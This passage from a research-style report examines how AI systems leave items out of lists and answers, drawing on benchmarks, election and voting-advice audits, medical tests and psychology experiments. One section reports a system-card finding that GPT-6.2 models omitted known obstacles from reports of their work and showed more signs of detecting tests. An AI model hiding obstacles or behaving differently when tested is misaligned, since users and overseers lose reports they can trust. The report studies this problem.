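Kim and colleagues call the calibrated estimates "usable stopping signals" and suggest ending a search once the bottom of the range passes a threshold that the user has chosen. This works only for modest thresholds, because no estimate can exceed 100%, so the bottom of the range can't exceed 62% for GPT-oss-120b or 26% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With either model, a user who wanted assurance of having 80% of a topic would never get the signal to stop. The 90% guarantee is an average over cases like those used for calibration, so margins calculated from Wikipedia articles carry no guarantee for a list of suppliers. Stronger models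 might have much smaller margins, since the six in this study were all open models or small commercial ones.

### Reporting a known gap

A model can also run into a gap while working and leave it out of its report. OpenAI tested for this before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

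*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that report, relays OpenAI's summary that the models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This failure differs from those in AbsenceBench and SeekerGym because the models had already met the obstacle and didn't have to infer that something was absent. The equivalent for a list would be an agent that couldn't open one region's register of firms and presented the other regions' firms as the full national list.

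Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An instruction to report obstacles doesn't give a model information about files it never looked for, so the improvement suggests that the models already had this information and left it out. Users of other systems could try asking which sources the agent couldn't open, although OpenAI's result applies only to its own instructions in Codex. Older models sometimes report such problems unprompted. GPT-5 Pro, for example, reported that it couldn't open the Excel file of airport rankings.

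These tests may understate the problem. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested. If GPT-6.2 Astra reports obstacles more carefully when a task looks like a test, it will leave more of them out in ordinary use.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules that cover gaps a model knows about. In its January 2026 constitution for how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to share relevant information by default. Other considerations can outweigh this, such as danger to third parties, the legitimate business reasons of a company that builds a product on Claude, or the information not being useful enough. Anthropic also counts deliberately creating a false impression through selective framing as deception. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, the corresponding document, OpenAI similarly treats deliberately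 misleading a user by leaving out key facts as a form of lying.

The rules against deception apply only to deliberate omissions, so an agent that lists three of six clinics because it never found the others has broken neither of them. Both companies also want their models to express uncertainty honestly, which could cover gaps that a model merely suspects. But a model can follow that rule and still mislead if its estimates of what it is missing are as poor as those in SeekerGym. The exception for business reasons also allows incomplete lists. A shop's assistant may have good reason to list only what the shop sells, but a customer who asked for every suitable product would need to know about that limit.

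### Why factuality tests overlook omissions

Most tests of whether long answers are factual can't detect omissions. The usual procedure, described in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026), is to split an answer into single claims and check each one against the web. This measures only precision, the share of claims that are correct, so a list containing only Harvard and Yale would get full marks even if other universities belonged on it.

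One early remedy scores an answer by its number of correct facts, up to a fixed target. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the right target is hard to choose and that the score doesn't identify the missing facts. If the target is five, an answer with any five correct facts earns full marks, even if it omits the most important fact.

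They instead compare the answer with a collection of background texts on the same question. Comprehensiveness is the number of relevant facts from those texts that the answer covers, divided by the number of relevant facts they contain. Dejl and colleagues tried three ways to calculate it:

- Break the answer and the texts into single statements, discard the irrelevant ones, and have a model decide for each pair whether one statement implies the other.
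- Have a model write questions about the content, answer them once from the answer and once from each text, and compare the results.
- Give one model everything at once and ask it which facts the answer covers and which it lacks.

The pairwise method requires the model to make 13,900 comparisons if the answer contains 20 statements and the texts contain 100. It was also the least accurate of the three methods. When Dejl and colleagues checked 50 outputs of each method by hand, 48% of the pairwise outputs were fully correct, compared with 66% for the question method and 88% for the single request.

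The single request may have succeeded where models struggled to find missing lines in AbsenceBench because the omissions were easier to notice. The hand-checked cases came from a set in which the background texts contradict each other, so an answer that reports only one side leaves out something conspicuous. On a second set with longer texts, the single request sometimes failed to match a fact in the answer with the same fact in different words. Its accuracy also depended much more on which model carried it out than the question method's did. With only 50 cases, the true figure for the single request could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%.

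Dejl and colleagues then used the two better methods to score open models on 500 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each model received three relevant web texts and an instruction to be comprehensive. The best, GPT-oss-120b, covered 71% of the relevant facts by the question method and 83% by the single request. The worst, Qwen2.5-72B, covered 66% and 73%. The models therefore left out a noticeable share of the relevant facts even when given the sources, although some of those facts may not belong in a simple explanation. The choice of method changed GPT-oss-120b's score by more than the difference between the best and worst models, so the figures are better for comparing models than for estimating how much a reader is missing. The score also treats the background texts as complete, so it can't detect the omission of a fact that they all lack, and an answer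 loses points for leaving out a falsehood that one of them contains.

### Scoring against a list of required facts

GAMUT, the test that Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues built at Meta, specifies in advance what a complete answer should contain. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it. Most of the photographs were taken with smart glasses. Each question has a checklist of about 15 points, which a language model drafted from web research and people then revised. Another model grades each answer against the checklist. The checklist makes omissions easier to find, as the markers did for missing lines, because it lists every fact the grader should look for.

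GAMUT's checklists require every item in what it calls a strict list, such as the core ingredients of a dish, but only a minimum number of items in a flexible list. For example, if a question has seven acceptable dishes, an answer might need to name only two to meet the main requirement. It earns some extra credit for each of the seven it names, and any other dishes don't affect its score. About half of the questions include a strict list, and 86% include a flexible one.

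In GAMUT, a point scores 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if the answer partly meets it and 0 if it is missing. A contradiction subtracts 2 and counts as two points in the total that the score is divided by. Suppose an answer meets six of ten equally important points, partly meets one, omits two and contradicts one. It scores (6 + 0.5 − 2) / 11, or 0.41. If it had omitted the contradicted fact instead, it would have scored 6.5 / 10, or 0.65. A model would therefore have to be about 71% sure of that fact before including it raised its expected score. Although GAMUT penalises omissions, a model that is only 60% sure of a date would still score higher on average by leaving it out.

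The overall score gives 60% of the weight to essential points, 30% to useful ones and 10% to background. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of the 14 models with 58.7%. The table shows how the unweighted points divided for some of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2 | 12.9 | 32.6 | 5.2 |
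| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 14.2 | 9.2 | 68.3 | 8.3 |

Every model omitted far more than it got wrong. The newer of the two Claude models contradicted the checklist half as often as the older one but omitted more of it. A test that checked only the claims in each answer would probably show only an improvement. GAMUT also ranks the newer model higher on the photographs, 53.1% to 50.5%. When the researchers rewrote the questions to name their subject, so that the models didn't need the picture, the older model scored higher, 62.1% to 59.9%.

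The 29.2% doesn't measure how often the best model leaves members out of a list. Some points are missing because the model didn't recognise the object in a blurred photograph, and naming the subject raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 73.7%. Other points are background that many readers wouldn't miss. Longer answers also have an advantage, because extra material is penalised only if it contradicts the checklist.

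Gemini 3.1 Pro's first place also calls for some caution, because it drafted the questions and checklists and graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.8, as grader, ranked the 14 models in the same order, which largely rules out favouritism in the grading. But the checklists may still favour Gemini if they happen to contain the facts it tends to recall.

GAMUT and the measures from Dejl and colleagues, like F1, give a model no credit for saying that its answer is missing something. These tests could encourage developers to build models that leave less out, but not to make those models report what is still missing.

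### What a useful warning contains

A warning such as "This list may be incomplete" helps readers only if it appears more often under incomplete lists than under complete ones. If it appeared under every list, people would soon stop reading it. Suppose that 40% of a system's lists are incomplete. With the warning on every list, each one would still have a 40% chance of being incomplete as far as the reader could tell. If the warning appeared on 80% of the incomplete lists and 10% of the complete ones, the chance would be 84% for a list with the warning and 13% for a list without it.

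However, a model's own estimate of how complete its answer is makes a poor trigger for selective warnings. If warnings had relied on these estimates in SeekerGym, most of the models would have issued them almost at random or, like Gemini 2.0 Flash, given no warning when they had found very little. Asking a model to look for gaps produces false alarms instead. GPT-5.1, for example, proposed additions to more than half of the answer keys that were already complete.

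Events in the search are more dependable signs that something is missing. The software around a model can record that a page didn't open, that a query returned nothing, or that the agent reached its limit on searches, all without knowing how many members the set has. In the QS run, the list of searches would have shown that no search was run for the US top ten.

A model can also use such a record to decide what its warning should say. For the QS question, a useful note would have been: "I did not find the full US top ten, so I left out universities whose US rank I could not confirm. Columbia, Princeton and Stanford are worth checking." With this note, unlike "Confidence: 55%", the reader knows to check one ranking and three universities. If the agent in the Fresno example searched only the city, as its results suggest, it could have written a note that someone looking for an appointment could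 act on immediately: "These are the clinics I found in the city of Fresno. I did not search other towns within 65 miles, such as Madera, Merced and Tulare."

A complete list can also carry a specific note, such as "All 12 firms on the regulator's register as of 1 March", which gives the reader a source, a date and a number to check. If a system routinely added such notes, a list without one would look doubtful.

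Specific notes can still fail to tell the reader what is missing. An agent that reports every failed page makes the one that mattered hard to find, so it should mention only obstacles that could plausibly have hidden members of the set. It also can't report a town it never thought of, so a note that describes where the agent looked is safer, because the reader may know of other places to look.

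## Observations of chatbots in use: parties, businesses and treatments left out

Researchers chose the questions in the tests described so far because they could establish the full answers in advance. People also ask chatbots whom to vote for, what to buy and how to treat an illness, and many of those questions have no complete list to check the answer against. Audits of such answers are closer to everyday use, but it is often unclear whether a missing item is an error. The clearest cases are questions such as "Who is running for governor?", which ask for every candidate and have an official answer.

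### Candidates missing from election answers

Before the 2026 midterm elections, the American pro-democracy group States United collected 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search feature for *AI and Elections*. Nearly all were about voting in Arizona, Michigan or Pennsylvania. The researchers found no factual errors, but 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out at least one declared candidate. The figure was 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state. Google's written summaries were incomplete about 43% to 44% of the time for each office.

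These percentages are based on few answers. The figures for governor are consistent with 16 incomplete answers out of 18 from ChatGPT and 4 out of 9 from Google, so ChatGPT's true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 97%. Every answer about Arizona's governor's race was incomplete, compared with 77.8% for Michigan and 44.4% for Pennsylvania.

Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and more were still filing. Either fact could explain the missing names, because even a chatbot that rarely omits any given candidate will often miss at least one of nine. States United blames the changing field, because AI systems that update only occasionally will lag behind new filings. It also found that ChatGPT cited Wikipedia more than five times in an average answer about governors, and that hardly any answer about candidates linked to a state's election website. To find out whether the sources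 were at fault, an auditor would have to check whether the cited pages named the missing candidates. If they did, ChatGPT dropped the names after retrieving the pages.

ChatGPT was much more likely to refer voters to an official source when they could already see that it couldn't answer their question. When asked for the nearest polling place, which depends on the voter's address, it mentioned a state election site 88.2% of the time. For the other questions, it did so 33.6% of the time.

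*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a larger test by The Washington Post. The newspaper asked six chatbots for guides to all the races and candidates at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. Every voter had a House race on the ballot, so each guide should have identified the congressional district. 48% of the guides named no district, and 22% of those that did name one got it wrong, so about 41% of all the guides gave the right district.

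ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity gave the wrong district least often, but only because they usually gave no district at all, so a comparison of error rates alone would have favoured them. One answer could also combine several faults. For an address in Maryland's 4th district, Google AI Mode named the 5th and reported that Steny Hoyer faced a Republican challenger, whom it didn't name. Hoyer had announced his retirement in January, so the answer named no one who was running in either district.

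The guides usually included a warning about possible errors or a suggestion to use a state lookup tool, but these often came after a long answer. Amazon told the newspaper that it had found the cause of its errors and paused voter guides on its Alexa assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies voting information. Google replied that its systems automatically check generated claims against trusted data. Such a check could catch a wrong district but not a missing one, because an omission leaves no claim to check.

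These two audits tested only English. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put the same questions to six models in English and Spanish in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 questions an ordinary voter might ask, on matters such as identification and postal voting. For each question, they compiled a reference answer with everything a voter would need, including deadlines and exceptions. They counted an answer as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still fail, for example by having their ballot rejected because the answer left out a required step.

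| Answers | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |
| Incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% (the remainder) |

Most of the decline in Spanish therefore came from answers that were accurate but incomplete. The drop varied widely between models. The share of answers that were both accurate and complete fell from 89% to 82% for GPT-5.5 and from 61% to 38% for Meta's Muse Spark.

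The questions and the underlying facts were the same in both languages, so the language of the request very probably caused the difference. But the models could search the web, and a Spanish question may lead to different pages, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models wrote less complete answers in Spanish or found less complete sources. The percentages of incomplete and outdated answers are probably higher than a national survey would find, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies.

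### Parties that chatbots rarely recommend

A voter who asks a chatbot which party to support wants the best match, so leaving a party out is an error only if it fits the voter better than a party the chatbot names. A small share of voters ask for this kind of help. In survey results from the University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 thought they were likely to use AI for political advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

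Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested four chatbots as voting aids. In *AP warns* (2025), it compared them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that show how closely each party's positions match a user's. According to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok. The authority gave them the preferences of 1,500 fictitious voters and asked for the three parties that matched best.

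The chatbots ranked either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Four parties almost never came first: the farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the orthodox Protestant SGP, and DENK, which campaigns for people with a migration background. This held even when a voter's answers exactly matched the views of one of them.

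The exact matches are much better evidence than the 56%, because when a profile copies the CDA's positions, the CDA should come first whatever the other profiles contain. Comparing the chatbots' choices with polls is less informative, since the fictitious voters need not have held the same mix of views as the Dutch electorate, and real people also vote for reasons other than policy. *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, a Reuters report on GMA News, put the two leading parties at 20% and 16% in the polls, so the chatbots favoured them well beyond their public support.

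This pattern can be found only by collecting many answers. A single user with the CDA's views who received the PVV as a first choice might find the advice odd, but could not know that the CDA hardly ever came first for anyone.

The authority urged chatbot companies to prevent their systems from giving voting advice. In March, the interior minister told members of the Dutch lower house that the report had helped prompt talks with the companies (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The minister added that no Dutch body had the power to act against AI voting aids that gave unreliable information.

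Municipal elections followed that month, and many Dutch parties stand in only one municipality. NL Times reported on 12 March that the regulator had warned that chatbots ignored these local parties. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the encrypted email company Beeble, reports that under 1% of recommendations across five chatbots named a specific local party. The figure is second-hand, but a low share is plausible because models have little text to learn from about a party that exists in only one town.

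Researchers in Denmark and Germany have run similar tests with different benchmarks.

| | Netherlands | Denmark | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1,500 fictitious profiles | Fictitious voters built from candidates' answers | 6,022 survey respondents |
| Favoured parties | PVV, GroenLinks-PvdA | Red–Green Alliance, Moderates, Liberal Alliance | AfD |
| Neglected parties | BBB, CDA, SGP, DENK | Conservatives, Venstre, Denmark Democrats | Die Linke, BSW |

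The Danish team, led by Stephanie Brandl, tested models from several developers in February and March 2026. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the team built the fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper-style matching questionnaire. Some models never gave first place to the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats. Candidates sometimes disagree with their own party, so a model could reasonably recommend another one occasionally, but never recommending the party is harder to defend if the profiles included its candidates.

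For Germany, Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used the opinions of real people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Each had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash received these numbers and recommended a party. As a benchmark, Atkinson and Saproza calculated how well each of seven parties fitted each voter:

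fit = −(*w*₁|*x*₁ − *z*₁| + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *z*₂| + *w*₃|*x*₃ − *z*₃|)

Here *x* is the voter's position on an issue, *z* is the party's position according to political scientists, and *w* is the issue's importance to the voter. The best possible fit is zero. For example, if a voter is at 9 on immigration and rates its importance as 5, a party at 10 loses 5 points and a party at 6 loses 15.

Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29%, compared with 19% under the formula, and the far-left Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%. It hardly ever recommended the BSW, a party that split from Die Linke. The shortfall for Die Linke is about 180 people in a sample of this size.

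Following Gemini's advice would have moved just over half of the respondents to a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and about 12% to a party further away. The gains were largest among people with little interest in politics or little formal education. An assistant can therefore improve people's choices on average even if it almost never suggests one of the options.

### Why a party might go missing

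Obscurity may explain some of the omissions, because models recall little-known facts less reliably. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data than Die Linke or the BSW. The Dutch local parties fit this explanation too. But obscurity can't be the whole explanation, because the CDA and Venstre are old parties that have led national governments, and any model that can discuss Dutch or Danish politics must have been trained on text about them.

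Failed searches can't explain the uneven recommendations the Danish team found. According to the University of Copenhagen, the team tested the models on what they had already learned in training.

Another possibility is that a chatbot has information about a party but misplaces it politically. If Gemini treated Germany's main centre-right party, the CDU/CSU, as softer on immigration than it is, it would send voters who want less immigration to the AfD. Most of Gemini's extra AfD recommendations did go to people whom the formula had matched with the CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and Gemini sent most of those matched with Die Linke to the centre-left SPD. When Gemini differed from the formula, it usually picked another party on the same side of politics.

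Counting only first choices can make a small misjudgement look like a total omission. If a chatbot always rated the CDA slightly below another party that suits the same voters, the CDA would never come first, even though it was a close second every time. The Dutch authority asked the chatbots for three parties, so the second and third choices could show whether this happened, but its headline figures are for first choices.

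The way Atkinson and Saproza used Gemini may also have contributed. They gave it files of 20 voters at a time and had it add a column of recommendations. In the experiments with word lists, some models did noticeably worse when they handled many items in one request, so a voter who asks only about themselves might get a better match.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens attributes the failures to the way chatbots work, including training data that nobody outside the companies can verify. That may be right, but its test can't confirm it, because it compared only the final recommendations, which are the same whether a chatbot failed to recall a party, placed it wrongly or avoided it. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge they can't be certain of the source.

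The auditor could narrow the possibilities by giving the chatbot every party's positions along with the voter's. If the CDA then came first for voters who share its views, the chatbot had previously lacked the party's positions or failed to use them. If the CDA still lost, the auditor could swap its name with the PVV's and leave the positions unchanged. If the recommendation then followed the name rather than the positions, this would show that the chatbot was responding to something other than policy.

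### Product lists that change from one request to the next

The same request can produce a different list each time, so one answer is weak evidence that a chatbot systematically leaves something out. Rand Fishkin of the audience-research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks AI recommendations, measured this variation for brands and products. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, 600 volunteers put 12 fixed prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* gives the total as 2,961 runs. For ChatGPT and Google's AI, the chance of getting the same brand list twice was below 1 in 100, and the order was even less stable.

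A repeat rate below 1% is compatible with a fairly stable group of favourites, because an exact repeat is a very strict test. Suppose a chatbot chooses from 12 brands and includes each one independently 80% of the time. Two lists agree on a brand if both include it or both omit it, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They agree on all 12 with probability 0.68¹², or just under 1%. Yet the average list has between nine and ten brands, and two lists share nearly eight on average. Some of the variation in the volunteers' lists may also come from differences between their accounts and locations.

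The volunteers asked for recommendations, so the lists were selective, and a brand's absence from some of them is not an error. However, a buyer may take one answer as the chatbot's fixed list of the best brands, when another request would have produced different names.

The variation determines how many times an auditor needs to repeat a question. A brand that appears in 20% of answers will be absent from any single answer 80% of the time, and from ten answers in a row 11% of the time. That probability falls below 5% at 14 answers. An auditor who asks only once therefore has little basis for reporting that a business "doesn't appear".

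Some of the election results have the same problem. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each prompt once, so a single incomplete answer about Ohio doesn't show that the model always answers that question incompletely. Their averages over hundreds of answers are more reliable. The Dutch result is more reliable still, because chance alone is very unlikely to have kept the same four parties out of first place across 1,500 profiles and four chatbots.

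### Treatments and tests missing from medical advice

A doctor who asks how to manage a patient rarely requests a complete list, but expects the answer to include every step that matters. Leaving out an urgent scan is an error even if everything else is correct. Evaluators can therefore build a reference list of those steps even when the question doesn't ask for a list.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) uses 1,100 tasks based on consultations in which a primary-care doctor asks a specialist for advice. The cases cover ten specialties and include 4,249 possible actions, which experts rated an average of three times each, for a total of 12,747 ratings. With these ratings, the study could count both harmful recommendations and failures to recommend something necessary, and assess how severe the harm might be.

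Researchers tested 20 general language models and four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the advice directly could have led to severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

The 24.6% is the worst result, and it measures potential harm in test cases, not injuries to patients. The share of omissions also depends partly on which actions the researchers included, because each necessary step is a chance for a model to leave something out and each tempting but dangerous treatment is a chance to recommend something harmful. Still, the ratings weigh errors by severity, so trivial gaps don't account for the 80%.

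The clinical tools did better than the general models, which suggests that access to medical sources helps, but the tools may also differ in their underlying models and instructions. General models improved when several worked together on a case, perhaps because one supplied a step that another had missed.

*IatroBench* (2026) tested six models and also scored omissions separately from harmful advice. The hypotheses and analysis plan were registered in advance, which leaves less room to pick favourable results afterwards. Higher scores in the table mean more harm.

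| Model | Harm from omissions | Harm from what the model advised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 gave less harmful advice than Mistral Large but left out more that mattered. A model could produce this result if its training penalized dangerous statements more than omissions, as some scoring rules do. But caution doesn't explain all the results, because Llama 4 Maverick had by far the most harmful omissions and nearly the most harmful advice. It may have had less medical knowledge or applied it less well.

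The scores also came from Claude Opus, which was one of the six models under test and had the lowest omission score. A model may not notice that a step is missing if it would have left out the same step, so Claude Opus's own score could be too favourable. The gap between the two kinds of harm is also less certain for GPT-5.2 than the averages suggest. The registered test for omission harm, which treated each scenario as one observation, gave a statistically significant result for five of the six models but not for GPT-5.2 (*p* = 0.08).

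Advice with serious gaps can still help a doctor. *First, do NOHARM* includes a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians, in which those with AI assistance performed better than those with conventional resources. The physicians may not have noticed what the AI left out, because the steps it included could explain the improvement on their own.

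## Experiments on people: how a missing option changes a decision

A person who uses an incomplete list could adjust for what is missing, for example by trusting the list less or looking for other options. Decades before chatbots existed, psychologists were testing whether people do this.

### The car that won't start

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on the reasons a car might fail to start. They arranged the reasons in a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". They showed the full tree to 93 people, and gave two other groups, of 29 and 26 people, trees with three of the named branches missing (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). Everyone estimated how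 many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

Failures from the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that category should have risen by their share. The table gives the average estimates in per cent.

| Branch | Full tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
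| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct figure for "all other problems" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The group with the first shortened tree should have added 39 percentage points to "all other problems" but added only 6. They spread the rest over the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start. A list that omits some risks can therefore make the total risk look smaller.

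Everyone had read in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which is about as much as users learn from a chatbot's standard caveat. Despite this warning, people didn't allow enough for the missing branches.

Slovic and colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Those who saw the first shortened tree put 21.5% of failures under "all other problems". Based on the estimates of mechanics who saw the full tree, the figure should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. By their figures, the mechanics did a little better than that, moving about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with about 16% for the students. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference is uncertain. A later study,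 *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

Some of the participants' answers may have been more reasonable than they look. The instructions described the branches as "major deficiencies", so participants who saw three of them could fairly assume that anything left out was minor. They might also have counted a starter fault as a battery problem when the tree had no better place for it. The result is just as relevant to AI lists either way, because a chatbot's user has the same reason to assume that the main items are present and may also put a problem in a listed category that doesn't quite fit.

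### Missing facts about a product

Frank Kardes, David Sanbonmatsu and other consumer researchers have studied a related failure they call omission neglect, in which people often fail to allow for information they haven't been given. Someone who knows three facts about a camera should hold a moderate, tentative opinion of it, because its other features could be good or bad. In experiments, people often form strong and confident opinions anyway, especially when they judge one product on its own. Comparing two products probably helps because people can see from one description what the other leaves out.

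*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people more often notice missing information unprompted when they judge something near rather than distant, and when they think in concrete rather than abstract terms. A traveller might therefore notice that a hotel's description doesn't mention parking when booking a room for tonight, but overlook the omission when planning a trip for next year. People who notice such gaps tend to make more appropriate evaluations.

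Noticing a gap doesn't always help, though. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) explain in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that people who notice a gap often fill it with a guess and then treat the guess as knowledge, which makes them more confident. For example, a shopper who sees no battery life listed for an expensive camera may assume from the price that the battery lasts a long time.

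This research is mostly about products that are listed with some facts missing. A product left off the list is probably harder to notice, because it doesn't leave a blank cell in a comparison table.

### When an automated aid stays silent

People who have come to rely on a machine to point something out can miss it even when the evidence is in front of them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a study published in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students performed simulated flights in which they had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch four gauges and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced most of these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

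The aid did not flag six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports these results as miss rates of 41% and 3%.

Excessive trust doesn't fully explain this. On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, yet they still missed events it left out. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map missed more events.

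Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. They gained 11 correct responses on the events for which the aid gave sound advice, but lost some of that advantage on those where it was silent or wrong. Similarly, most users of an AI list may end up with more good options than they would have found on their own, yet miss one that they would have found without the list.

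In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried three remedies: a second crew member, training, and the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. None had a significant effect on missed events, which averaged 1.85 out of six. In their published account, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that training about over-reliance did reduce the other main error, following wrong instructions. The "Verify" prompt illustrates why omissions are harder to prevent. It appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so students had no prompt when it gave none. Similarly, a chatbot's advice to check each entry doesn't prompt readers to look for missing ones.

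The comparison with lists is limited because the students could detect every missed event by looking at a gauge or a map on the same screen, while the reader of an AI's list usually has no such display.

### How the options on offer affect the choice

Research on consumer choice often divides a purchase into two stages. People first narrow the market to a consideration set, the few options they will seriously compare, and then choose from it. An option left out of the set can't be chosen, however good it is. In earlier models, shoppers formed this set themselves and stopped adding brands when the effort of evaluating another outweighed the likely benefit. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that platforms now also shape the set through search, ranking and filtering.

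Leaving out an option can also change the choice among those that remain. Guo and colleagues retell how the retailer Williams-Sonoma added a larger and more expensive bread maker to its range. Sales of its existing model rose, although its price and quality had not changed, presumably because it now looked like the moderate choice. A list that omitted the expensive model could therefore make a shopper less likely to choose the cheaper one, even if that shopper would never have bought the expensive one.

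Guo and colleagues model this theoretically with three products. A is the best and most expensive, B is in the middle, and C is the cheapest. Shoppers in their model give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out more in a comparison. Suppose a shopper who sees A and C picks A because the difference in quality is large. An assistant then shows that shopper A and B, which are the two best options for them. The difference in quality is now small, A's higher price stands out, and the shopper switches to B. For some shoppers, the quality they lose is worth more than the money they save, even after A's price has fallen.

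The assistant in this model ranks every product correctly and includes the best one, yet some shoppers end up worse off. The market is hypothetical, and Guo and colleagues find that other shoppers can gain enough to outweigh these losses. The result still suggests that recall of the best options isn't all that matters in a shortlist, since the poorer options can also affect the choice.

### Choosing from an AI's shortlist

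Few people see the full market alongside an AI's shortlist, so researchers have to infer how much the shortlist limits them. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) linked people's conversations with chatbots to their later visits to 20 large online retailers. They looked at days on which a shopper opened a product page at a retailer that the chatbot had suggested along with a particular product. On 44% of those days, the shopper viewed a product from the chatbot's answer to them. When the researchers instead compared the shopper's views with a similar answer given to someone else, the figure was 1.5%.

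Shoppers opened the recommended product's page within a day after only about 2 in every 100 answers, up from 0.02 in earlier weeks. They also more often viewed products that the answer hadn't named, with the rate rising from 1.4 per 100 answers to between 2.6 and 3.5. A shop's own pages can therefore make up for part of what a chatbot leaves out, though presumably not for products that only other shops sell. Iannelli and Ai, who work for the marketing firm Scrunch AI, observed shoppers without assigning them to different answers, and they measured visits rather than purchases.

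*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports randomised experiments in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

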